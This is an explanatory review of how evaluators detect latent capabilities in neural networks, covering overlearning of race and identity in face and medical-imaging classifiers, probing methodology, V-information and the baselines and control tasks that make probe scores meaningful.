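# Detecting Capabilities a Model Has but Was Never Trained to Use

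## What does it mean for a model to have a capability it was never trained to use?

A latent capability is something a model does not do in normal use but that someone can get it to do with much less data or training than starting from scratch would take. Latent capabilities matter because many promises about AI systems concern the limits of what they do or know. A hospital may accept an X-ray model on the understanding that it detects disease without using a patient's race, and a developer may release a language model on the understanding that it contains no useful knowledge about making pathogens. Checking such a promise is harder than checking that a model does its job, because the evaluator is looking for something the model does not normally show.

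Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, trained a small neural network to tell men from women in photographs of faces, without any race labels. A separate predictor, given only the network's intermediate values, then predicted the person's race correctly 62% of the time, compared with 43% for always guessing the most common race. They call this overlearning, which means learning to recognise properties that are not part of the training objective.

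The input is a photograph of 50 by 50 pixels with three colour values each, so 7,500 numbers. The network passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes on a new list of numbers. Training adjusts the weights over many labelled examples until the final answers are mostly right. In this network, the last list before the answer has 64 numbers. That list is the representation (every layer has one, but people often mean a late one), and the layers that produce it are the encoder. The output head is a short final step that turns the 64 numbers into "man" or "woman". In symbols, the encoder E turns an input x into a representation z = E(x), and the head C turns z into a prediction, so the whole model is C(E(x)).

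The 64 numbers have no labels such as "beard" or "race", so nobody can tell what they represent just by looking at them. To test for a particular property, an evaluator can freeze the encoder (hold its weights fixed) and train a probe, a small model that predicts the property from the representation. In fine-tuning, the evaluator attaches a new head and continues training on a modest set of new examples, letting the encoder's weights change too. Song and Shmatikov also fine-tuned gender classifiers to classify race and personal identity, which they called "re-purposing".

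### Five claims about one network

Someone who hears about the face classifier may come away believing any of these:

1. The photograph contains information about race.
2. A probe can decode race from the network's representation of the photograph.
3. The network's own man-or-woman answer depends on race.
4. With a little adaptation, the network becomes a working race classifier.
5. The network, as deployed, already reports race.

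In everyday speech all five come out as "the model can tell your race", which is why people slide from one to another.

An evaluator can show that the photograph contains the information without using the gender network, by finding any predictor that beats guessing on new photographs. This does not show that the network keeps the information, because each layer can discard it. For example, if an encoder turned every photograph into the same 64 numbers, a probe could not use them to tell photographs apart. An encoder's representation cannot contain more information about a property than the photograph does. Information theorists write this as I(S; Z) ≤ I(S; X), where S is the property, X the input and Z the representation, and I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other.

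Layers also change the format of the information they keep. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of what different fields mean by "representation", gives the eye as an example. The signal leaving the retina carries the identity of the object in view, but a simple linear readout cannot extract it until the brain has processed the signal further. An encoder can therefore lose information overall and still make what remains much easier to read.

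A claim about decoding therefore has to specify the kind of probe. A property is decodable when a stated kind of probe predicts it from the representation better than a stated baseline, on examples held out from the probe's training. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of why the kind of probe matters. Suppose two independent features, each either 0 or 1 and rarely 1, are represented by a single number h, equal to the first feature minus the second. We can read a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second, and this rule fails only when both features occur at once. The best linear predictor, however, recovers only half the variance of each feature, no matter how rare the features are. So a failed linear probe does not show that a property is absent from the representation.

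A successful probe does not show that the network uses the property. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) concludes that successful decoding is necessary for establishing use but not sufficient. The paper explains why with a diagram of coloured shapes, and the same idea can be shown with numbers. Suppose a representation has two entries, a and b. The gender head computes a + b, and a probe for race computes a − b. Raising a and lowering b by the same amount changes the race reading but not the gender score.

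To establish dependence, the evaluator has to change the race information in the representation, leave the rest alone, and check whether the man-or-woman answer changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying networks' internals, describes two ways to do this. The evaluator can delete the direction that a probe found or swap in the value from another input. If the answer changes, that is good evidence of dependence, provided the edit disturbed nothing else. If it doesn't change, that is weaker evidence of independence, because the network may carry the same information by a second route.

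It also matters whether "output" means the model's scores or its final answer. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives an example in which a model must answer 0 or 1. The model gives the answer 0 a score of 0, gives the answer 1 a score of Z − 2, where Z is the correct answer, and picks whichever scores higher. The score for 1 is always −2 or −1, so the model always answers 0. The correct answer can be read from the model's scores even though it never affects which answer the model gives.

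A model's output can depend on a feature too weakly to be useful for predicting that feature. For example, a gender classifier might give slightly lower scores to faces from one racial group. Its output would then depend on race, but the difference could be far too small for anyone to infer a person's race from the score. A model can also be adapted to predict a feature that its original output doesn't depend on, because a new head can use information that the old head ignored.

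To test for adaptation, the evaluator fine-tunes the gender network on a small set of photographs with race labels, trains a fresh network on the same set, and compares the two on new faces. If only the fine-tuned network does well, the original network contributed to its success, and the capability was latent. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, treat the fine-tuned network as, strictly speaking, a new model, and the ease of producing it as indirect evidence about the old one. They suggest using the amount of computation needed as a rough measure of how hard a capability is to bring out.

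Researchers define "latent" differently. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) uses the word only for capabilities that prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal numbers while it runs) can bring out, and counts anything that requires explicit training as absent. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) bases the distinction on whether further training makes behaviour within the model's reach more likely or extends that reach, regardless of the training method. The broader usage, in which elicitation means bringing out an existing ability by prompting, probing or a small amount of further training, suits a subject that includes image classifiers, which take no prompts. However, it requires specifying the amount of training each time.

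The remaining claim is about the network as people actually run it, and it is false for the gender classifier, which has no way to output a race. Somebody would have to supply a new head, labelled examples and access to the network's internals. But the missing step can be very small. In the model that always answers 0, adding 1.5 to the score for 1 makes every answer correct. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) note in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a latent capability may look the same as an absent one to an evaluator who compares only demonstrated behaviour. The difference shows up later, when someone with little data or money tries to bring the capability out.

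To show that a deployed model already does something, an evaluator has to observe it doing so reliably under deployment conditions. A single success proves little because it can be a coincidence. Harding and Sharadin imagine a user who tells a chatbot to output 57 whatever comes next, and then asks for 23 plus 34. They suggest testing whether the answer changes correctly with different numbers and stays the same when the question is reworded.

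### Inferring a property and carrying out a task

For a single property such as race, age or authorship, decoding is most of the capability, because a working probe is already the predictor. The probe can do harm without any change to the model's outputs. For example, some systems run the encoder on a phone and send only the representation to a server, partly to protect privacy. Anyone who intercepts that representation and can run the encoder on their own labelled examples can train a probe to infer the property from the representation.

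Breaking into a computer system, or working out how to make a toxic molecule, takes several steps, with later steps using the results of earlier ones. Harding and Sharadin observe that many capabilities require a model to track properties of its input and to manipulate them. A probe can provide evidence of the tracking. For example, if a probe could read the position of every chess piece from a language model's representation of a game, that would be evidence that the model keeps a record of the board, but the model might still fail to produce a legal move. Tasks with more steps are also harder to complete. A model that gets each of ten independent steps right 90% of the time completes the whole task about 35% of the time.

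Theoretical results also support distinguishing between storing features and computing them. Shi and colleagues review results on how wide a layer must be (how many numbers it must hold) for each. The width needed to store d yes-or-no features grows only with the logarithm of d. Computing them takes more width. For certain families of logical tasks, the number of new features that a network of fixed depth and width m can produce grows no faster than m²/log m, so the width has to grow roughly with the square root of d. If the number of features increases 10,000-fold, the width needed to compute them increases about a hundredfold, while the width needed to store them increases by a fixed amount. These limits apply to what networks of a given size can do across a whole family of tasks. They don't show what any particular trained model has learned, but they do make it unsafe to conclude that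 a model can do a task because it stores the necessary ingredients.

To test whether a model can do a task of several steps, the evaluator has to run the whole task and try hard to elicit the capability. Probes remain useful for deciding where to look, as Barez and colleagues recommend. A failed probe is no more conclusive than a successful one, because the model may reach the result in a way nobody thought to probe for.

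### Four ways of restricting scope

A scope-restricted model is one that its developer intends for only certain tasks. Developers commonly restrict models in four ways, each meant to guarantee something different.

| Restriction | What it promises | What would break the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow training task | Training rewarded only this task | Evidence of some other training objective |
| Data filtering | The training data left out material on the subject | Such material turning up in the data |
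| Removal of a named attribute | A stated class of predictors cannot recover the attribute from the representation | A predictor of that class that recovers it |
| Limits on outputs | The deployed system does not produce certain outputs | One such output from the deployed system |

Taken literally, the promises of a narrow task and of filtered data cover only how the developer made the model, not what it contains. The gender classifier was trained exactly as promised. Song and Shmatikov see a problem here for the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, which requires organisations to disclose their purposes in collecting personal data. In their view, nobody can determine from a trained model everything it has learned, so nobody can disclose it.

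Filtering more plausibly limits content, since a model cannot memorise a document that was never in its training data, but the model can still combine what remains. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) points out that a model can generalise from patterns learned in training to produce outputs that do not appear word for word in the data. A user can also supply the missing material later, in a prompt or through fine-tuning.

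Attribute-removal techniques aim to remove information from a model's representations. Adversarial debiasing trains the encoder to do its task while preventing a second network from predicting a protected attribute, a personal characteristic such as race, sex or age that the model is not supposed to infer or rely on. Concept erasure changes representations so that a stated class of predictors can no longer recover a named property. Song and Shmatikov point out that every technique of this kind known to them needed a list of attributes to remove and training examples in which those attributes occurred. Claims that such a technique has removed information therefore don't cover attributes that nobody listed.

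Machine unlearning is a related form of removal that targets the influence of particular training data. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term, defines success as matching the model that training without those data would have produced. By that standard, many methods presented as unlearning only limit outputs, by training the model to refuse or making certain answers less likely.

Limits on outputs include refusals, content filters and, in the simplest case, a head with only two possible answers. Harding and Sharadin argue that if a filter never fails, the system of model plus filter lacks the ability, but the model inside still has it in masked form. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) similarly distinguishes the component of a language model that turns representations into words, which can suppress an answer, from the layers beneath it, which still encode the information. These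 limits may be enough for a public chatbot if users can reach the model only through the company's interface. They offer much less protection once the developer publishes the weights, because anyone who downloads them can leave out the filter, attach a new head or train the refusals away.

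## Do models trained for one task learn to recognise other things?

The face classifier whose representation revealed race was one of seven networks that Song and Shmatikov examined. Four processed photographs, two processed text and one processed medical records. For each network, they chose a property outside its training task and tested for it in two ways. In the inference test, they trained a probe on the network's final representation. In the re-purposing test, they fine-tuned the network's early layers, with new layers on top, and compared the result with a network trained from scratch on the same small dataset. The last column below gives the lowest and highest difference in accuracy across five dataset sizes. A positive number means the re-purposed network was more accurate.

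| Training task | Property to read out | Always guessing the most common answer | Inference test | Re-purposed minus fresh network (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from a face | Race | 42.52% | 62.18% | +0.25 to +4.72 |
| Gender from a face (second collection) | Which of 500 people it is | 1.42% | 33.65% | +7.01 to +15.07 |
| Indoor or outdoor scene | Which of 365 scene types | 1.37% | 31.03% | +2.06 to +4.42 |
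| Age of a tweet's author | Which of 151 authors | 6.93% | 38.46% | +7.30 to +12.99 |
| Score of a Yelp review | Which of 137 authors | 15.88% | 33.09% | +0.33 to +8.45 |
| Identity from a cropped head | Whether two heads come from one photo | 68.50% | 87.95% | +1.33 to +6.50 |
| Mortality risk from medical records | Age, in nine bands | 16.00% | 32.52% | −1.21 to +0.35 |

The probe in the inference test was a small neural network with layers of 256 and 128 units, so it could find patterns that a linear probe would miss. It also trained on a large labelled set, half the size of the original network's, which for the first row means around 9,000 faces with race labels. So these figures show that the information is there, but not that it is easy to extract.

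A probe might recognise a property only because the property is correlated with the training label. Song and Shmatikov checked for this with Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), and report values between 0.03 and 0.15. That is plausible for race and gender, but their figure of 0.044 for identity and gender is hard to believe. Each person has one gender label, so identity fixes gender completely and V should be 1. Even so, gender alone can't explain how well the probe identified people. The best anyone could do knowing only the gender of each face is to name the most common man for every man and the most common woman for every woman. That would be right at most 2.84% of the time, twice the 1.42% in the table, while the probe was right 33.65% of the time.

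The scene result has a different weakness because the indoor/outdoor network started from layers already trained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs. Its ability to tell one kind of room from another may come mostly from that earlier training rather than from the indoor/outdoor task. The network that identifies heads has the same weakness. The two gender networks did not start from ImageNet layers, so they are better evidence.

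All seven inference results use always guessing the most common answer as their baseline. Beating it shows that the representation contains information about the property, but not that training is the reason, since even an encoder with random weights preserves some information about its input. Song and Shmatikov did not compare their results with those from an encoder with random weights.

### Gender classifiers that saw only one race

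To check whether the result in the first row depended on training photographs of several races, Song and Shmatikov trained four more gender classifiers, each on faces of a single race. They then tried to infer race from the classifiers' representations of White, Black, Asian and Indian faces. The inference test gave 61.95% for the classifier trained only on White faces, 61.99% for Black, 60.85% for Asian and 60.81% for Indian, compared with 62.18% for the original classifier trained on several races.

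These encoders were trained without examples of racial difference, and leaving that variation out lowered scores by at most about 1.4 points. The probe still needed labelled faces of all four races. Presumably the features that separate men from women within one race, such as jaw shape or the shading around the eyes, also differ somewhat between races. So a developer who removes a kind of variation from the training data can't assume that the encoder won't capture it.

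### Does the original training give a head start?

The re-purposing test comes closer to showing that a model has a latent capability. The small datasets were 2% to 10% the size of the original training set, or roughly 400 to 2,000 faces in the case of race.

In Song and Shmatikov's table, re-purposed networks outperform networks trained from scratch in 32 of 35 comparisons, although the text says they always do. All three losses are on the medical records, where the two wins are also tiny. Yet age could be decoded from the network trained on those records at twice the rate of guessing. The records consist of 112 yes-or-no features, with age removed, and a new network apparently learns to estimate age from them about as well as the re-purposed one does. A property can therefore be easy to decode from a representation even if the original training didn't help.

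For race, the head start is real but small, at 4.72 points with the smallest set and 0.25 points with the second-largest. The 0.25 could easily be noise, since the table gives one value per cell and no measure of run-to-run variation. The evidence is much stronger for identity and tweet authorship, where the gain is at least 7 points at every size. Even there, the comparison measures accuracy at a fixed amount of data, not how many more examples a fresh network would need to catch up, which is what the claim of "much less data" is about.

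### Why it happens

Song and Shmatikov offer two explanations. The first is that different tasks on the same kind of input need the same early features. To test this, they trained one network to predict gender and another to predict the sensitive property (race in one dataset, identity in the other), then measured how similar the two networks were at each layer.

Their measure, linear CKA, works as follows. Pass the same images through both networks and record the numbers at a chosen layer of each. This gives two tables, X and Y, with one row per image. Subtract each column's average, then compute

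CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 if the two layers arrange the images in the same way, apart from rotation and overall scale, and 0 if no column of one table correlates with any column of the other. It needs no matching of individual units between the networks, which is convenient because unit 12 in one network has nothing in particular to do with unit 12 in another.

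The early layers of the two networks were very similar, and became so very early in training. Early layers of one had little in common with late layers of the other. This fits the explanation, but similar early layers do not explain why race can still be read from the gender network's last 64 numbers. In the collection with 500 named people, the late layers of the gender and identity networks were also similar, which may be why identity could be read so clearly there.

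The second explanation is that complicated training data pushes a network towards more general features than its task needs. The researchers trained one gender classifier on photographs of 50 people and another on the same number of photographs of 500 people, then compared each with its own random starting point. The network trained on 50 people stayed closer to its starting point, so more varied data moved the representation further. But distance from a random start isn't the same as overlearning. A direct test would check whether race or identity was easier to read from the 500-person network than from the 50-person one, and they report no such test. They present this explanation as a conjecture, which seems appropriate.

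They also suspect that overlearning is unavoidable for some tasks, partly because most of their attempts to train out the sensitive properties either left those properties readable or made the model worse at its task.

### Networks trained to predict race from scans

Recognising race from medical scans is more surprising than recognising it from photographs of faces, because radiologists generally believe that they cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray. But the best-known results come from networks that researchers trained to predict race, so they are not examples of overlearning.

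Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained standard image networks to predict whether patients described themselves as Asian, Black or White. They report AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The networks scored 0.97 to 0.99 on three large collections of chest X-rays, and 0.91 to 0.98 on X-rays from a hospital system whose data was not used in training. Networks for other scans scored somewhat lower, with up to 0.96 for chest CT and 0.81 for mammograms.

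Gichoya and colleagues then looked for a simple explanation and mostly failed to find one. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, and disease labels alone reached at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and build together reached 0.65. Clipping the brightest pixels to remove information about bone density left the networks' AUROC at about 0.95. The networks usually did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole. They could still predict race from images so heavily filtered that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

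In one of their experiments, however, a network trained on data with an equal distribution of disease scored 0.75, far below the usual 0.97 or so. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, which lowers scores by itself, but the drop is large enough to make disease look more important than it does from the labels alone.

Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, argue that such networks may predict race through other characteristics. They too trained networks directly, on ultrasound videos of the heart from two Californian hospitals. Their Stanford network identified sex with an AUROC of 0.93 but race with only 0.71 to 0.74, and at the other hospital, Cedars-Sinai, the race scores fell to 0.63 to 0.71.

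They then deliberately skewed the training data. In the balanced version, half of the White patients and half of the others were men. In the most extreme version, all the White patients were men and all the others were women. They did the same with age, dividing patients at 65. As the skew increased, the AUROC for race climbed from 0.53 at its lowest to 0.85 at its highest, approaching the score for predicting age or sex itself. In the reverse experiment, skewing the racial mix barely changed how well networks predicted sex or age.

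This proves that a confounder (a characteristic that happens to go along with race in the data) can produce a high race score. It is weaker evidence of how much of an ordinary score comes from confounders. A network that had learned only to recognise sex would score 0.84 on race only if the test patients had the same extreme skew. In the real Cedars-Sinai data, 58.5% of White patients and 54.1% of Black patients were men, and matching the sexes lowered the AUROC for identifying White patients only from 0.59 to 0.57. A model given only each patient's list of illnesses, with no videos, supports the argument better. It reached 0.62, about as good as the video networks from that hospital. Duffy and colleagues do not extend their conclusion to X-rays.

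Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025), in *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, trained a classifier to tell Black from White participants using heart MRI scans from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. It was right 96% of the time on whole images, 91% with the heart blurred out, and 55% on images cropped tightly around the heart. Accuracy was also 55% when they matched participants for age and body-mass index. The classifier seems to have relied mainly on body fat and image artefacts (distortions from the scanning process).

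*RadDiff* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined chest X-rays with an AI system that describes differences between sets of images. The system attributed the racial differences to how staff took the X-rays rather than to anatomy. This is suggestive at most, since the system's top answer was right only 47% of the time on its own benchmark.

If the worry is that someone will infer a patient's race, it matters little whether the network uses bone, fat or the machine's settings, but the source does affect whether the inference will work at other hospitals. A network that relies on one hospital's practices may fail at another, so tests at other hospitals are more informative than a high score at the hospital that supplied the training data. On those tests, the chest X-ray networks did far better than the ultrasound ones.

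### Reading race from networks trained for something else

Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) tested for overlearning in *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the 2022 study. They trained one network to detect disease in chest X-rays and another to recognise individual patients, froze both, and trained a probe for race on each. The journal version's list of experiments omits this test.

Three later studies took a similar approach. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) and *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) started from networks for diagnosing disease. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used CheXzero, which had learned to match chest X-rays with radiologists' reports on them.

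| Study | What the network had learned to do | AUROC for race |
|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and colleagues | Detect disease | 0.86 (Black patients) |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Recognise individual patients | 0.83 (Black patients) |
| Yang and colleagues | Match X-rays with reports | 0.78 (Black patients) |
| *From Detection to Mitigation* | Diagnose disease | 0.77 |
| Sutariya and Petersen | Detect disease | 0.64 (0.62 on another hospital's images) |

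All of these scores are better than guessing but well below what direct training achieves on chest X-rays. The fairest comparison is within the 2021 study, where a network of the same design, trained on race using the same collection of X-rays, scored 0.95 against the disease network's 0.86. So the disease networks carry information about race, but it would be wrong to say of them that "AI can tell your race from an X-ray with 98% accuracy", because they scored lower than 0.98 and that figure is not an accuracy.

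Differences in method may help explain the spread from 0.64 to 0.86. Sutariya and Petersen deliberately used methods that earlier work had found to reduce bias. They used only X-rays taken from the front or back, kept one image per patient, and randomly rotated and flipped images during training. They also tested on a set with similar numbers of each disease in each racial group, so the new layer could gain little by using disease as a stand-in for race. The two studies differ in too many ways to say which choice mattered most. Still, how much a disease network reveals about race evidently depends on more than the task, and a developer has some influence over it.

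Yang and colleagues also compared the model with three radiologists, each with over ten years' experience of chest imaging. The radiologists judged each patient's sex, age band and race from 480 X-rays, chosen to include equal numbers from each group. A logistic regression on the frozen model's representation scored 0.92 for identifying women, 0.94 for patients aged 18 to 40 and 0.78 for Black patients. The radiologists did fairly well on sex, much worse on age, and hardly better than guessing on race. The regression had an advantage because it learned from labelled examples, while the radiologists had no practice at the task. The comparison therefore shows that experts don't learn to recognise race from X-rays in their normal work, but not whether they could learn to.

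CheXzero, too, is more general than a model trained for one task. It began as CLIP, OpenAI's general model for relating images to text, and it still accepts text, so Yang and colleagues could also test it without further training. They compared each X-ray with sentences stating that the patient was of a particular sex, age or race, and took the best match as the prediction. This worked less well than the regression but still beat guessing for most groups. A user can therefore get such predictions by writing suitable sentences, without labelled data or access to the model's weights.

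Models with broader training may retain more of this kind of information. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, compared a general-purpose chest X-ray model, whose training included over 800,000 X-rays, with an ordinary disease-detection network. They tested whether men differed from women, and each racial group from the others, along the three directions in which each model's representations varied most. With the test patients balanced for age and disease, 10 of the 12 comparisons showed a significant difference in the general-purpose model, and 4 of the 12 did in the disease-detection network. The models also differ in their data and training method, so this one comparison does not establish a general rule about breadth.

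The heart MRI study closely parallels the single-race gender classifiers. Lee and colleagues trained networks to outline the chambers of the heart, using training sets that ranged from entirely White to entirely Black, and then classified race from the encoders' representations. Accuracy was about 95% for every mix, including the two with only one race. These figures come from just 84 test participants, and the paper does not describe a separate group for fitting the classifier, so the 95% may be too high. Still, the mix made no difference, and outlining a heart has little to do with recognising race.

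*Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models* describes at least one apparent exception, a network that reads pathology reports and identifies where in the body a cancer began. Its important features overlapped very little with those of a separate model trained to predict race, and the shared features contributed far more to predicting cancer site than race (0.40 against 0.06 on the study's importance score). Pathology reports describe tissue and do not normally mention race, so they may contain less information about it than an image of a whole chest. However, comparing lists of important features is a weaker test than training a probe, because information about a property can be spread across many features that appear on neither list.

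## What can a probe establish about a representation?

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that a probe's score depends not only on the representation but also on the kind of probe, the probe's training data, and the model's training data. An evaluator has to rule out these other explanations before crediting a score to the encoder.

### The procedure

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether race is decodable from the gender classifier's representations.

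1. Freeze the encoder, so that nothing in the test can change it.
2. Run photographs with race labels through it and save the numbers from every layer.
3. Divide the photographs into training, validation and test sets, keeping all photographs of one person in the same set.
4. For each layer, fit two probes on the training set. A linear probe turns a weighted sum of the numbers into probabilities, and a small neural network can also use more complicated combinations.
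5. Choose the layer and the probe's settings by their scores on the validation set.
6. Run the chosen probes once on the test set and report those scores.

If photographs of the same woman appear in both the training and test sets, a probe can recognise her and repeat her label from training without learning anything general about race. If the photographs come from several hospitals or websites, the evaluator should also hold out a whole source, because a probe can likewise learn a source's quirks.

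Language researchers did most of the early work on probing, and their probes can memorise words that appear in both the training and test sentences. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) tests for this by excluding some words from all of the probe's training sentences. Memorisation affected neural-network probes more than linear ones.

Keeping the test set untouched until all choices are made prevents luck in those choices from inflating the reported accuracy. With 600 test photographs, a probe whose true accuracy is 60% will typically score about 2 points higher or lower by chance. If an evaluator tried 32 equally good layers on those photographs and reported the best one, that layer could easily score 63% or 64%. Barez and colleagues also recommend repeating the test with different random seeds and different splits of the data.

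### Training can only make information easier to extract

The data processing inequality is the rule that a representation cannot contain more information about an attribute than the input does. This is true because anyone with the input and the encoder can compute the representation.

Mutual information, the quantity in the inequality, measures what an ideal reader could work out if it knew every regularity in the data and had unlimited time to apply them. A trained network has learned some of these regularities, such as which facial features tend to go with which sex, but the ideal reader already knows them. Training can therefore help only ordinary readers, by putting information into a form they can use.

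Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, take the argument further. They studied BERT, a language model that gives each word in a sentence a representation that depends on the other words. They assume that BERT never gives two different sentences the same representations, which is very likely. The ideal reader could then recover the sentence from its representations, so the representations contain the same information as the sentence about grammar, or anything else. On this measure, how much BERT encodes about grammar doesn't depend on how well it was trained.

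Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the ideal reader with a limited one. They give the example of an encrypted message, which contains as much information as the original text but is useless to anyone who can't decrypt it. Their measure, V-information, first requires choosing a set V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. For a property S and a representation Z, it is

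I_V(Z → S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S | Z).

H_V(S | Z) is the lowest average value of −log₂ p that any predictor in V can achieve, where p is the probability it assigns to the correct value of S given Z. H_V(S) is the same minimum without Z as input. The difference, H_V(S) − H_V(S | Z), is the number of bits of uncertainty about S that predictors in V can remove by using Z.

For example, suppose a patient's temperature is 2 degrees below normal, 1 below, 1 above or 2 above, with equal probability, and that patients are ill exactly when they are 2 degrees off. Without the reading, the best prediction is a 50% chance of illness, which gives a loss of −log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit. Let V be logistic regression, the usual linear probe, whose predicted probability can only rise or only fall with the temperature. It cannot give high probabilities at both ends and low ones in between, so its best prediction is still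 50% for every reading. (A steep curve could be right about three of the four readings, but it would give the correct answer for the fourth such a low probability that its average loss would exceed 1 bit.) The V-information is therefore 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

Now suppose an encoder squares the difference from normal. Patients who are ill get a 4 and the others get a 1, so logistic regression can tell them apart with confidence arbitrarily close to certainty, and the V-information rises to 1 bit. The mutual information is 1 bit both before and after the squaring. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this is consistent with the data processing inequality because the processing makes existing information more usable without creating any.

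V-information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the estimation error that, for typical sets of predictors, shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. The bound is looser for more complex sets. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals ordinary mutual information.

### Strong probes or simple ones?

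Pimentel and colleagues argue that evaluators should always use the most accurate probe they can find. Averaged over enough data, a probe's loss in bits cannot be lower than the uncertainty about a property that remains once the representation is known. Subtracting that loss from the initial uncertainty therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the representation and the property. If the initial uncertainty is 1 bit and a linear probe's loss is 0.8 bits, the representation contains at least 0.2 bits about the property. If a neural network's loss is 0.5 bits, the linear probe's bound is still valid, but the neural network gives a tighter one of 0.5 bits.

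Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments show how far real probes are from ideal ones. In eleven languages, they trained probes to predict each word's part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from BERT and from fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. An ideal probe would do at least as well with BERT, because BERT's representation of a word also reveals which word it is. Yet the real probes did better with BERT in only five languages. In Turkish, they left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. Pimentel and colleagues blame the limited training data and conclude that researchers should concentrate on how easily information can be extracted.

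Hewitt and Liang (2019) observe in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation loses no information, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough data can learn any task from it. The probe's success may then depend more on the probe and its labels than on the encoder. This is an argument for simple probes, which can learn less of the task on their own. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) treat the choice of probe in *Conditional probing* as a hypothesis about how the representation stores the property. A linear probe, for example, tests whether a weighted sum can recover it.

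The two sides are mostly answering different questions. If a company promises that nobody can infer race from the representations its phones send to a server, an evaluator should use the strongest probe available, because an intruder would. If the claim is that training on gender made race easy to read, a powerful probe is a poor test, since it might have succeeded without that training. *Pareto Probing* (2020) suggests addressing both questions by plotting accuracy against complexity for a range of probes and comparing representations by their whole curves.

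### What to compare the score with

| Comparison | What a clearly better score rules out |
|---|---|
| Always guessing the most common answer | The score comes only from one answer being common |
| The same probe on the raw input | The property was just as easy to read before encoding |
| The same probe on an untrained encoder | The network's design is enough, without training |
| The same probe on an encoder trained on unrelated data | Any trained encoder would do as well |
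| The same probe with random labels | The probe could have memorised the answers |

Comparing a representation with the raw input can be misleading if each contains something the other lacks. If a representation holds only the parts of a property that are hard to read from the input, a probe on it may do worse than a probe on the input, and the encoder will look useless. Hewitt and colleagues address this with conditional probing, which gives one probe both the input and the representation, gives another only the input, and subtracts the second score from the first.

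In ELMo, a language model with two layers above its basic word vectors, the usual subtraction gave 0.20 bits for part of speech in the first layer and 0.16 in the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. So about half the apparent gap between the two layers came from information already available in the word vectors.

*What you can cram into a single vector* (2018) found that an untrained sentence encoder did surprisingly well when probed for many grammatical properties. The encoder took pretrained word vectors as input, so "untrained" describes only the encoder itself.

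Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised everything above them. Their probe's accuracy at part-of-speech tagging fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, randomised all of GPT-2, and the accuracy of a neural-network probe fell from 94.0% to 47.9%. The models and probes differ, but part of the contrast is probably due to the trained word vectors that Voita and Titov kept. Even 47.9% is far above the 12.6% accuracy of always guessing the most common tag.

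*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018) reports that untrained encoders fall sharply behind trained ones when the probe is trained on fewer labelled examples. Its explanation is that probes on untrained encoders do well by memorising which tag goes with which word, which takes many examples.

An untrained encoder is still a weak baseline for an image network, because almost any training on photographs produces useful detectors for edges, textures and shapes. An evaluator could test whether training on gender in particular makes race readable by training the same architecture on photographs of furniture and probing it for race. Belinkov describes a related control, in which researchers retrained language models on data where a property had the same value in every example. Probes could still learn to predict the property. This agrees with the results for gender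 classifiers trained on people of only one race, and it suggests that encoders can learn a property incidentally.

### Random labels and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how much a probe can memorise. For part of speech, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and used that tag wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be tagged as an adverb. No encoder could have learned these made-up tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

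| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

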